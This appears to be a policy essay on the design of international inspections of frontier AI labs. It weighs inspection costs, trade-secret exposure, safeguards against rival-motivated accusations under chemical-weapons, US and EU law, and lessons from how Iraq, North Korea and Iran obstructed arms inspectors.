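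Erasing the inspectors' computers protects the company but may also destroy evidence. In British practice, inspectors address this by writing a preliminary report before they leave, and the company can comment on errors and sensitive business information in the draft. Inspectors of AI labs would also need to preserve the records behind their conclusions so that later disputes about what the records showed could be settled. Ideally, they would leave a sealed copy at the site that neither side could open alone.

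The read-only access proposed for Whole-Lab Inspection does not prevent copying, because anyone who can read a file of weights can copy it. Inspectors' accounts should therefore not include access to the weights. The accounts would also attract hackers, since a single stolen password could expose the lab's messages, code and records. If inspectors use AI agents to search these records, the agents should have no more access than the inspectors.

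Even an inspector with read-only access could help a saboteur. AI Frontiers suggests that if the United States or China refused inspectors, the other could still slow its rival's AI development by secretly corrupting training data or attacking chips. An inspector who had spent months in a lab would know where the data was and who could change it. A state might reasonably fear that inspectors were gathering this information for sabotage in case the treaty broke down.

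### What a shutdown would cost

Inspectors might want a data center to stop work until they could enter, because continued operation could overwrite evidence. As an illustration, suppose that 100,000 chips stood idle for 108 hours, the longest delay the chemical timetable allows between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the lost computing time would cost:

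100,000 × 108 × $2 = $21.6 million

The chemical convention doesn't require a plant to shut down during this time, and it forbids exit monitoring from unreasonably hampering or delaying normal operations. A treaty that did require a shutdown would let a hostile state use inspections to cause large losses. If one data center received all 20 challenge inspections that MIRI's draft treaty allows against a country each year, and each stopped it for 108 hours, it would lose 90 days of work worth $432 million. The company might lose even more if the delay let a competitor release a better model first.

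Inspectors can usually preserve evidence more cheaply. They could require the company to stop deleting logs and checkpoints while the chips kept running. If they needed to inspect hardware, they could examine only 1% of the chips, reducing the cost of the same delay to $216,000. An accidental crash would also cost relatively little if the company saved checkpoints hourly, since it would lose at most an hour of computation, worth $200,000 in this illustration, plus the time to restart.

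These savings depend on what inspectors suspect. If they think a prohibited training run is in progress, letting the chips keep running may allow the company to finish it. It would then be reasonable to pause the suspicious job, but not every other job in the building.

### Whether rivals can steal the secrets anyway

AI Frontiers argues that much more exposure than the measures above allow would be acceptable, because a determined state can steal these secrets anyway. It notes that, besides using the bribes and network holes mentioned earlier, a foreign government could hide spyware in hardware before the company buys it. It predicts that if a country tried to race ahead, its methods would soon leak to its rival.

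The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar argument about chemical inspections four years before the convention entered into force. It predicted that the inspections might "only marginally increase the threat" of industrial espionage because spies had so many other methods. It also said the losses would depend on how often inspectors visited, what they already knew, whether they intended to spy and whether someone would pay well for the secrets.

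Judged by these factors, AI inspections are much more dangerous. In Britain, a plant that handles the second most sensitive class of chemicals receives an inspection every three to four years on average, lasting up to 96 hours. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, foreign inspectors could have access to a lab around the clock, or roughly 26,000 hours in three years. They would need to be experts in the technology, and their own governments would be eager for what they learned.

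Lawful access would also make theft easier. A spy has to find an insider or a weakness in the network, risks arrest, and may get only part of a method or an outdated document. An inspector could see the whole method, ask the engineers why it worked, and check whether the company still used it. AI Frontiers describes plausible ways to steal secrets but gives no example of a state stealing them from a frontier developer.

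The argument that secrets would leak anyway is more convincing for general methods than for weights. Many methods would spread within a year or two, and two countries that had agreed to a slowdown might accept losing them a little sooner. But a copied model would give the rival the finished product at once, without the cost of training it. Inspectors can read job logs or find out whether a company skipped a safety test without access that would let them copy the weights. If a determined state could steal the weights despite good security, that would be a reason to improve the security rather than to give the state's inspectors access.

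## Legal safeguards against unfounded and rival-motivated inspections

A company could harm a competitor by reporting it for a violation that never happened. The inspection would take up days of the competitor's engineers' time and expose valuable code to outsiders. A government could do the same to a company in a rival country. It is hard to tell from an accuser's motives whether a report is unfounded, because a rival may report a real violation and a false report may be an honest mistake.

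The law can stop a bad accusation when the accuser makes it, when someone decides whether to act on it, or during the inspection. After that, it can only limit the damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention has weak screening at the start and a review at the end. US law requires a judge's approval before inspectors enter, while EU law gives the developer most of its rights after the investigators have finished.

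### What the accuser has to put in writing

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests a challenge inspection must supply all appropriate information behind its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests. The Director-General of the OPCW checks that the request contains what the treaty requires and, if necessary, helps the requesting state complete it. The article does not require him to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

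Under the article, states should also, whenever possible, first ask the suspected state for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days. This could clear up a misunderstanding without an inspection. But the accusing state is free to skip this step, and in an AI case it often should, because 10 days' warning would give a guilty operator enough time to delete its logs.

Section 6724 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the notice given to a company before a challenge inspection to include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the requesting state provided. The company can use these to prepare an answer, but if it is guilty, it can also use them to work out what the accuser knows. An AI law would therefore need to make sure that the company preserved its records before it read the notice.

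The EU screens complaints from companies separately from warnings from experts. Article 89 of the AI Act lets "downstream providers" (companies that build a model into their own products) complain about a violation. They have to describe the facts, name the rules concerned and explain why they think the developer broke them. Limiting complaints to downstream providers excludes people with no connection to the industry, but not competitors, since a downstream provider may well compete with the developer it accuses. A competitor that didn't qualify could still write to the Commission informally, and the Commission can request information from a developer without suspecting a violation.

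Under *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for the Act's systemic-risk class. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, or 31 of 60 experts, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. The stated reason for this requirement is that an alert could have consequences for the developer (Springlex, 2025). To use this route, a rival would have to persuade 31 experts, which is much harder than writing a plausible complaint.

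### What a strict evidence rule would cost and save

It may seem obvious that inspectors should act only on strong evidence, but this would also protect some violators. As an illustration, imagine 1,000 data centers, 2% of which break the rules. That makes 20 violators and 980 compliant sites. Suppose rivals accuse half of the violators and 10% of the compliant sites. They would make 10 correct accusations and 98 false ones, so the share of accused sites that are violators would be:

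10 ÷ (10 + 98) ≈ 9%

Inspectors who followed up every accusation would therefore visit about ten compliant sites for each violator. Rivals' accusations would be useful even though most were false, because inspectors who chose 108 sites at random instead would expect to visit only about two violators.

Now suppose that a treaty required strong evidence, and that 60% of the correct accusations and 5% of the false ones met the requirement. The results, rounded to whole sites, would be:

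| Rule for choosing sites | Violators inspected | Compliant sites inspected | Violators not inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 sites at random | 2 | 106 | 18 |
| Every accused site | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Accused sites with strong evidence | 6 | 5 | 14 |

The strict rule would spare 93 compliant sites an inspection, but four more violators would escape one. It would be worth adopting only if missing a violator did less harm than about 23 needless inspections. That might be true of a violation such as a late report, but it is much less likely for a secret training run that produces a dangerous model, unless the inspections exposed extremely valuable secrets.

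The result also depends on how well the evidence separates true accusations from false ones. A careful violator leaves little evidence, and a hostile intelligence service may be able to forge much of it. If only 20% of the correct accusations met the requirement, the rule would let eight more violators escape, and it would be worthwhile only if each of them did less harm than about 12 needless inspections.

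The best safeguard is probably to require stronger evidence for more intrusive steps. A plausible tip could be enough for inspectors to count the chips in a building or ask the company to preserve its logs, but they would need much better evidence to read its training code. A rival with a weak accusation could then inconvenience the company somewhat, but would find it much harder to expose the company's secrets.

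### Who has to win the vote

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention only if 31 of its 41 members (three quarters) vote against it within 12 hours. They may do this only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Weak evidence is not one of these grounds, so a sincere request based on a single doubtful photograph would probably have to go ahead.

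The alternative is to require a majority in favour, as one version of MIRI's proposal does. On a council of 41, an inspection would then need 21 votes. Suppose 12 members consider a request justified, 12 consider it abusive, and 17 abstain to avoid offending either side. With only 12 votes on each side, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical rule but fail if it needed a majority in favour.

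The chemical rule protects the accuser, and the treaty as a whole, against members who are timid or friendly to the suspected state. But a wrongly accused state would have to admit inspectors even if 30 of the 41 members thought the request abusive. A rule requiring a majority in favour would give the accused state more protection, even if it was guilty. With enough allies, a guilty state could avoid inspection by keeping the votes in favour below 21, without persuading anybody that it was innocent.

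If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, neither can vote, but the convention still appears to require 31 votes to stop the inspection, all from the remaining 39 members. Nine abstentions would therefore be enough to let it go ahead. A great power with a few loyal allies could easily push through a doubtful request, so the vote would probably block only the most blatant abuse. The procedure is untested because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

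The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless members vote to stop it. For AI, that default would suit steps that reveal little, such as counting chips, because a mistaken inspection would do limited harm. Reading a company's code reveals more, so it would be reasonable to require a majority in favour, provided that neither side could vote and the members had more than 12 hours to examine the evidence. The company could keep a sealed copy of the disputed records at the site during that review.

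### Consent and warrants in the United States

An American plant owner can turn chemical inspectors away "for any reason or no reason". Section 6725 requires the government to ask for the owner's consent before every inspection, routine or challenge. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, normally at a hearing without the owner.

The government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, but it doesn't have to suggest that the plant has done anything wrong. Its sworn statement must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and what the inspectors want to search. For most kinds of plant, it must also show that inspectors have made no more than one routine visit that year. If the statement covers everything required, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.

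A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to believe someone has broken or is breaking the law. It must submit the accusing state's evidence and any other evidence it has, and the warrant must specify which areas, documents and computers the inspectors may examine.

This difference between the two warrants follows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In 1975 a workplace safety inspector asked to see the non-public part of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The manager, Ferrol Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained, and the inspector said no one had and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and refused to let the inspector in because he had none.

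In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to search a business against the owner's will. But the government can get one without evidence of a violation if it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. The Court mainly worried that, without warrants, inspectors would have almost unlimited freedom to decide whom to search.

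Neutral selection also helps protect companies from inspections instigated by rivals. If an AI inspectorate chose data centers by a lottery weighted by their number of chips, a competitor could do nothing to get a particular company inspected. The lottery would also make it hard for the chosen company to challenge the inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a court in Texas refused to cancel a safety inspection warrant against Mosher Steel after the Barlow's decision because the selection had been random and the warrant was properly limited.

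*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a later Supreme Court case, dealt with inspections as a form of harassment. Los Angeles police could demand to see a hotel's guest register at any time and could arrest on the spot any owner who refused. The court struck the rule down by five votes to four, saying that owners must be able to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Otherwise, an owner would risk arrest by refusing a search even if police had already searched the hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing.

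The city argued that a delay would let hotels falsify their registers. The court answered that police could still get a warrant in advance without telling the owner, and could guard the register until the hearing if they suspected tampering. AI inspectors could similarly take a hash of the disputed records before a judge considered the company's objections.

Congress could try to avoid the need for warrants by arguing that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry. The Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries by 2015: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running car junkyards. AI's dangers might support the argument, but its short history of regulation would not. Even in a closely regulated industry, searches without a warrant must follow a programme regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant. A challenge inspection prompted by a foreign accusation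 is neither regular nor predictable, so it would probably still need a warrant.

### Whether the Constitution defeats the treaty

In September 1996 the government assured the Senate that chemical weapons inspections were constitutional. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) predicted that most owners would consent. It argued that an administrative warrant would be enough for any declared plant, even in a challenge inspection, because such plants belong to a heavily regulated industry and their owners know that inspectors may come. The government might need a criminal warrant for an undeclared site.

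If it couldn't get one, the inspection might not take place. The department said the United States would still be complying with the convention, which lets a state take its constitutional obligations into account when it grants access.

Critics thought this would weaken either constitutional protections or the treaty. Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the Cato Institute, told senators that the more the United States did to make the inspections constitutional, the less they would achieve. He also objected to foreign officials exercising federal power on American soil, because they don't answer to the American people. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, predicted that the government would usually lack the evidence to get a warrant for a challenge inspection. They were writing about an early draft of the law, which would also have barred judges from issuing injunctions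 to stop an inspection.

Later that year Congress set a stricter rule than the Justice Department had proposed, requiring a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, even at a declared plant. The warrant requirement largely answers the objection that foreigners could search Americans without a judge's approval, but it also supports Pilon's argument that a constitutional inspection might be too weak to be useful.

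Suppose an AI treaty used the same American rule and China accused a company in Texas of hiding a training run. A baseless accusation would fail because the American government could not show probable cause. A true one might also fail if the proof was an intercepted message that China refused to show to an American judge. Under such a treaty, the strict evidence rule in the illustration would apply to every challenge inspection that an American company refused, however little the inspectors wanted to see.

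This is another reason to rely less on challenge inspections. If the law required every large data center to register and accept random visits, the government could get administrative warrants for those visits without accusing anyone. It would need probable cause only for undeclared sites and for special searches of declared ones.

### Inspectors who arrive with another question in mind

A rival with a weak complaint could also benefit from somebody else's stronger one. If inspectors are already going to a lab to check its chip records, they might be tempted to look into the rival's allegation too. Under the chemical treaty, the inspectors' mandate must match the request, and they may gather only facts about the suspected violation. It can be difficult to prove that inspectors have exceeded such a limit, but the German railway company Deutsche Bahn did so.

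In March 2011, European Commission officials searched Deutsche Bahn's offices for evidence that it gave its own subsidiaries unfair discounts on electricity for trains. Before the search, the Commission had told the officials about an unrelated third-party complaint, as Steptoe's *The Fine Line Between Fortuitous Discovery and Fishing Expedition* explains. That complaint concerned DUSS, a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary. During the search, the officials seized documents outside the subject of the inspection. On the second day, while they were still in the building, the Commission issued a new decision to inspect the DUSS allegations, according to Noerr's *Dawn Raids*. The Commission later issued a third inspection decision.

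The EU's Court of Justice annulled the second and third decisions in June 2015. According to a summary of the judgment by the competition law blog Chilling Competition (2015), inspectors who find evidence of another violation by chance may use it to open a new investigation. They may also receive background information, but only about the subject of the inspection. These officials already knew about the other complaint, so the court did not accept that they had found the documents by chance.

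This distinction makes sense for AI too. An inspector who is checking a training run and happens to see a message about a concealed accident shouldn't have to ignore it, but a competitor shouldn't be able to slip its own questions into the inspector's briefing. The danger is greater in an AI lab than in a railway office, because an inspector with access to all of a company's messages can search them for anything in seconds.

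To enforce the rule, an inspectorate would have to keep every briefing note and record every search its inspectors made. The company shouldn't see these records during the inspection, since they would reveal what the inspectors suspected. A neutral body could hold them until afterwards, when a court could check whether an inspector found the message while investigating the stated subject or by searching for the name of an unrelated project.

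Scope limits can also be too narrow. If a request named one training run and the company had moved the suspicious work to another, inspectors would need a quick way to extend their mandate. They could stay on site while a judge or a neutral panel decided, within hours, whether to widen the search.

### When the developer gets to answer

EU law gives a developer a detailed right to defend itself, but only late in the process. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the developer reply formally after the Commission has issued preliminary findings, its provisional account of what the developer did wrong. By then, the Commission may already have received the model's weights and tested the model.

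The developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline expires, but the Commission decides whether to grant it. Three weeks is very little time to repeat a complicated test of a model and explain why the Commission's result is wrong. The reply may be no longer than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes.

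The developer can also see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read the complete documents on the file, but may not reveal them to the developer.

This arrangement is well suited to complaints from competitors. If a rival submits test results that could reveal something about its own models, the accused developer's outside experts can check whether the results support the accusation without the developer's engineers learning anything about the rival's technology. But those engineers may be the only people who can spot a mistake. The outside experts have one week to request a version they can share with the developer, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional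 cases.

Even the outside experts cannot see some documents, including the scientific panel's correspondence and internal papers. A developer that suspected a rival of lobbying the panel would therefore struggle to prove it. The Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation, so the developer should at least see the evidence for the charge.

The regulation gives the accused developer, but not the company that complained, the right to see the file. Otherwise, a rival could file a complaint just to read the developer's answer. The complainant has a right to comment before the Commission closes a case without a fine. A developer that wants to keep its secrets must identify them when the Commission asks, or the Commission may treat them as not confidential. If the two disagree about whether a document is confidential, the developer has a week to object. If the Commission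 still decides to disclose it, it must wait at least another week, so that the developer has a chance to go to court.

Time limits protect developers from being pursued indefinitely over old accusations. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, but it must finish within ten years, not counting time spent in court.

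### Courts, damages and the price of a false accusation

A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision that demands access to its model, but bringing a case doesn't suspend the decision. The developer normally has to comply unless it persuades a judge to intervene quickly. Deutsche Bahn waited more than four years for its victory. Lexgo's *Information seized during dawn raids must relate to subject matter* notes that the Commission had by then stopped pursuing the DUSS allegation, so no further consequences were expected. A similar victory would be of little use to an AI company whose best training method had leaked in the meantime.

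During the American debate, Edward Tanzman proposed that companies be compensated for unconstitutional chemical inspections but not be allowed to stop them with an injunction, because he feared that an injunction would put the United States in breach of the treaty. Pilon replied that this turned a right into something the government could buy. For AI, compensation also can't undo the disclosure of a secret to a rival. A judge should be able to delay access to code or weights for a few days, but not the counting of chips or the preservation of logs. That would protect secrets without letting the company destroy evidence.

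After a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, the Executive Council must consider whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. Both states may take part in this review. If the council finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should bear any of the costs. The article governing these inspections doesn't oblige the accuser to pay and doesn't mention compensation for the company that lost time or secrets. The EU regulation sets no penalty for a downstream provider that makes a baseless complaint.

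The chemical treaty rightly treats abuse and error separately. If accusers had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, they would make fewer true accusations as well as fewer false ones. If the fear of paying halved both in the illustration, rivals would correctly accuse 5 violators and falsely accuse 49 compliant sites. About 9% of accused sites would still be violators, but inspectors would visit half as many violators. A penalty improves accuracy only if it discourages false accusations more than true ones, so it should apply to accusers who lied or made no serious attempt to check their evidence.

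For a company, the penalty could be a fine large enough to cover the victim's losses. A fine is less likely to deter a government, because even the $21.6 million that a 108-hour shutdown cost in the earlier illustration would be a low price for a leading AI lab's methods. A government would probably care more about losing its right to request inspections for a year or two. During that time, the treaty could let other members request inspections based on the suspended government's evidence, so that a violator wouldn't escape inspection merely because its main rival had once lied.

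## How host states obstruct inspectors

A warrant or a treaty deadline gets inspectors into a lab only if the host state enforces it. A government has far more ways to keep them out than a company does, because it controls the border, the police and the law. It can refuse openly, make excuses to delay, or secretly empty a building before a visit. If these fail, it can end cooperation altogether.

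Three countries have used nearly all of these methods against arms inspectors. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to accept the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. North Korea let the IAEA in in 1992 but refused to show it two suspicious sites the following year. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants.

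### Refusal under the host's own law

A host state's own law can allow it to refuse inspectors. Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code lets the President deny a request for a chemical weapons inspection at any facility in the United States merely by determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The President has this power although the preceding section makes it unlawful for anyone to wilfully refuse, delay or disrupt an authorised inspection.

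Although the President's refusal is lawful under US law, it could still violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires the host of a challenge inspection to let inspectors in and doesn't allow members to make reservations to its articles.

A similar clause for AI could exempt most of the American companies inspectors would want to visit. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The chemical clause covers "any facility", and "may pose a threat" is a low standard, so a President wouldn't have to show that the military work took place in the part of the lab inspectors wanted to see.

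The argument would often be plausible too. If a developer adapts its commercial model for an intelligence agency, the two versions probably share most of their weights and code, and perhaps their engineers. Inspecting the commercial model could then reveal a good deal about the secret one.

A state could lawfully refuse inspections on military grounds more easily for AI labs than for civilian nuclear plants. A nuclear-armed state can let the IAEA inspect a power station without revealing its weapons, because the two are in different places. A frontier AI developer cannot separate its civilian and military work as easily. A company that disliked inspections might even take a small military contract just to gain the exemption, and China would surely want the same right for its own companies. A clause that protected only particular rooms, datasets and models would weaken inspections much less.

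### Objections to names and visas

A state can object to the inspectors instead of refusing the inspection. In October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM, according to a United Nations chronology. It ordered them out on 13 November, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew most of its other staff. The Americans returned a week later, according to Fox News' *Iraq Inspections Timeline*.

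On 13 January 1998 Iraq stopped an inspection team led by Scott Ritter, an American. Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998) records that Iraq called him a spy and that the Americans rejected the charge. Iraq also complained that the team had too many American and British members.

In May 2025 two IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the plant. The IAEA returned the pages 12 days after the inspection and expressed regret. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors over the pages, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency considered this unjustified because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

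A host state could more easily make such objections to AI inspectors, because so many qualified people have worked for a competitor. It could reject them one by one for reasons that sounded sensible, or take three months to process each visa.

AI inspectors could work remotely instead of entering the host state, which isn't possible when inspecting a container of uranium. But they would still need an account, and a host state that controls the lab could also delay giving them one, as developers can delay model access during negotiations in the EU.

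### Disputes over what belongs to the site

In June 1996 UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for "sensitive sites" to take account of Iraq's legitimate security concerns. The following year Iraq declared that three sites on the inspectors' list were "presidential" and out of bounds.

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, travelled to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated a compromise under which a special group that included diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The first visits to all eight presidential sites ended on 4 April, according to the United Nations. By then, Iraq had had about six months to remove anything it didn't want the inspectors to find. The visits established that inspectors could enter the sites, but they could prove very little about what had been there in the autumn. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, limits arguments over a perimeter to a fixed number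 of hours.

Iraq also tried to stop inspectors from taking evidence away. In September 1991 IAEA inspectors found many documents about Iraq's attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them, and when the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq kept them in the site's parking lot for four days. It let them leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action. In November 1996 Iraq stopped UNSCOM from sending remnants of missile engines abroad for analysis, but allowed it the following February.

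A host state could obstruct AI inspectors with a law against exporting data. Inspectors could then read logs in the lab but couldn't send logs or model checkpoints to experts abroad. Many countries already restrict exports of personal or sensitive data, so it would be hard to prove that such a law was meant to obstruct an inspection.

A host state could also dispute the boundaries of an AI lab more easily than those of a nuclear plant. A company may have its offices in one city, rent chips in another and store its logs with a cloud provider in a third. If inspectors had the right to enter "the lab", the host could show them the offices and truthfully say that the servers belonged to somebody else.

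### Sites that the host calls military

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including plutonium it said it had extracted from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. By July the agency had found from samples that the plutonium and the waste didn't match each other or the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might therefore have more plutonium than it had declared. The agency couldn't tell whether the extra amount was grams or kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

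Two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre seemed likely to hold waste that could settle the question. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one, which looked like a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that it had another level below ground. American satellite images showed that North Korea had tried to disguise both sites with trees and other camouflage, according to a history of the case on a United Nations website.

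In January 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA examine the sites properly. It said they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and it objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. On 9 February Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection, which lets the agency seek access beyond routine visits when a state's information is inadequate. He told North Korea that calling a site military didn't exempt it. He also offered to discuss ways to protect its secrets, as long as they didn't make the inspection less effective.

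North Korea then gave several reasons not to receive a team. On 10 March it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war". Two days later it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision it later suspended. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.

In February 1994 North Korea accepted inspections at seven declared sites, but not at two other sites that had raised suspicion. As the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites* pointed out, this put the dispute back where it had been a year earlier. A deal with the United States that October froze North Korea's plutonium production and postponed the question of the two sites for years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

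A host state could similarly obstruct inspection of an AI lab by classifying the lab as secret. This would be easier than in the nuclear case because the government wouldn't have to disguise the site, and its claim that the site was military would more often be partly true. Inspectors would also find it harder to disprove the host's account. The IAEA could contradict North Korea because the plutonium samples contained physical traces of their history that officials couldn't alter. If AI inspectors found that a company's computing records didn't add up, the host could often blame the gap on inefficient chips, and the inspectors might be unable to show otherwise without entering the classified site.

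### Evidence that disappears before the visit

In June 1991 inspectors in Iraq tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away. The inspectors failed to stop the vehicles, but international teams later seized the machines and supervised their destruction.

Inspectors did much worse with documents. In July 1992 UNSCOM had reliable information that the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad held archives on banned weapons. Iraq kept the inspectors out for more than three weeks, and the evidence they gathered afterwards was consistent with someone having removed material during the delay. In March 1996 Iraq delayed entry to five sites by up to 17 hours. The Washington Institute, a think tank, says inspectors entered one site that month a day late and reported that all the important documents were gone. In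 September 1997 UNSCOM inspectors waiting to enter another site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning papers and dumping the ash in a river.

Uranium is also easier to move than a factory. On the day Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfers. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

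The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency can no longer tell how much is left or where it is. It also doesn't know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

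Like the calutrons, an AI lab's chips are bulky, so an exit search has a fair chance of catching a large number of them. The lab's logs and weights are more like the papers, except that nobody has to physically carry them away. On a connection of ten gigabits a second, the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take about 13 minutes to reach another country, and satellites would not detect the transfer.

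A host state could move forbidden work to a site outside the agreement, such as a data center in a country that hadn't signed the treaty. The new site would need enough chips, so a very large training run would be hard to move at short notice. Smaller experiments, or the use of a finished model, would be much easier to move than a uranium enrichment plant.

### Pressure on the people who know

In August 1996 the Security Council condemned Iraq's attempt to impose conditions on UNSCOM's interviews with Iraqi officials. Iraq had good reason to fear what a well-informed person might say, because General Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, had fled to Jordan a year earlier.

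UNSCOM's investigations had already forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme, but Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. After Kamel defected, it admitted that it had done so and that the programme was far larger than it had claimed. It also handed over many documents from a chicken farm, where it said Kamel had hidden them. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days.

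A host state could order an AI lab's staff not to speak to inspectors, or insist that an official attend the interviews. If the state classified the lab's work, employees who discussed it with inspectors could go to prison, whereas people who break an ordinary confidentiality agreement usually risk being fired or sued.

A state would probably find it harder to keep AI staff quiet than nuclear scientists, as long as the AI staff work for an ordinary company. They change employers often, have former colleagues across the industry and can find well-paid work abroad. That difference would disappear if the state moved the forbidden project to a small, loyal team.

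### Ending cooperation

Iraq partially suspended cooperation with UNSCOM in the summer of 1998. The Security Council unanimously condemned the suspension, but Iraq ended all cooperation on 31 October, and UNSCOM withdrew. Iraq backed down on 14 November and the inspectors returned that month, but they left again on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002, and they left again in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion.

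Iran's refusal has been less complete. The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because the bombing had made the country unsafe. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. In August Iran proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would first send a report and then negotiate access.

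Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, according to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi, quoted in the Iranian news agency IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

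American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's chief said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

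In the autumn of 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had access to only one site in Iran, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In November the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would not open the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met its demands (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, added that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections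 without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran denies that it has suspended its safeguards obligations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the board that Iran was unable to perform them. He relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one for obligations that have become impossible to perform and one for a fundamental change of circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had stopped inspecting first.

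This argument is strongest for bombed sites while attacks continue, and much weaker for the undamaged sites in Tehran, which Iran opened in the autumn of 2025 and then closed again. Iran also hasn't told the agency what happened to its uranium, which it could do without admitting inspectors. The denial is also hard to reconcile with a law whose purpose was to suspend cooperation.

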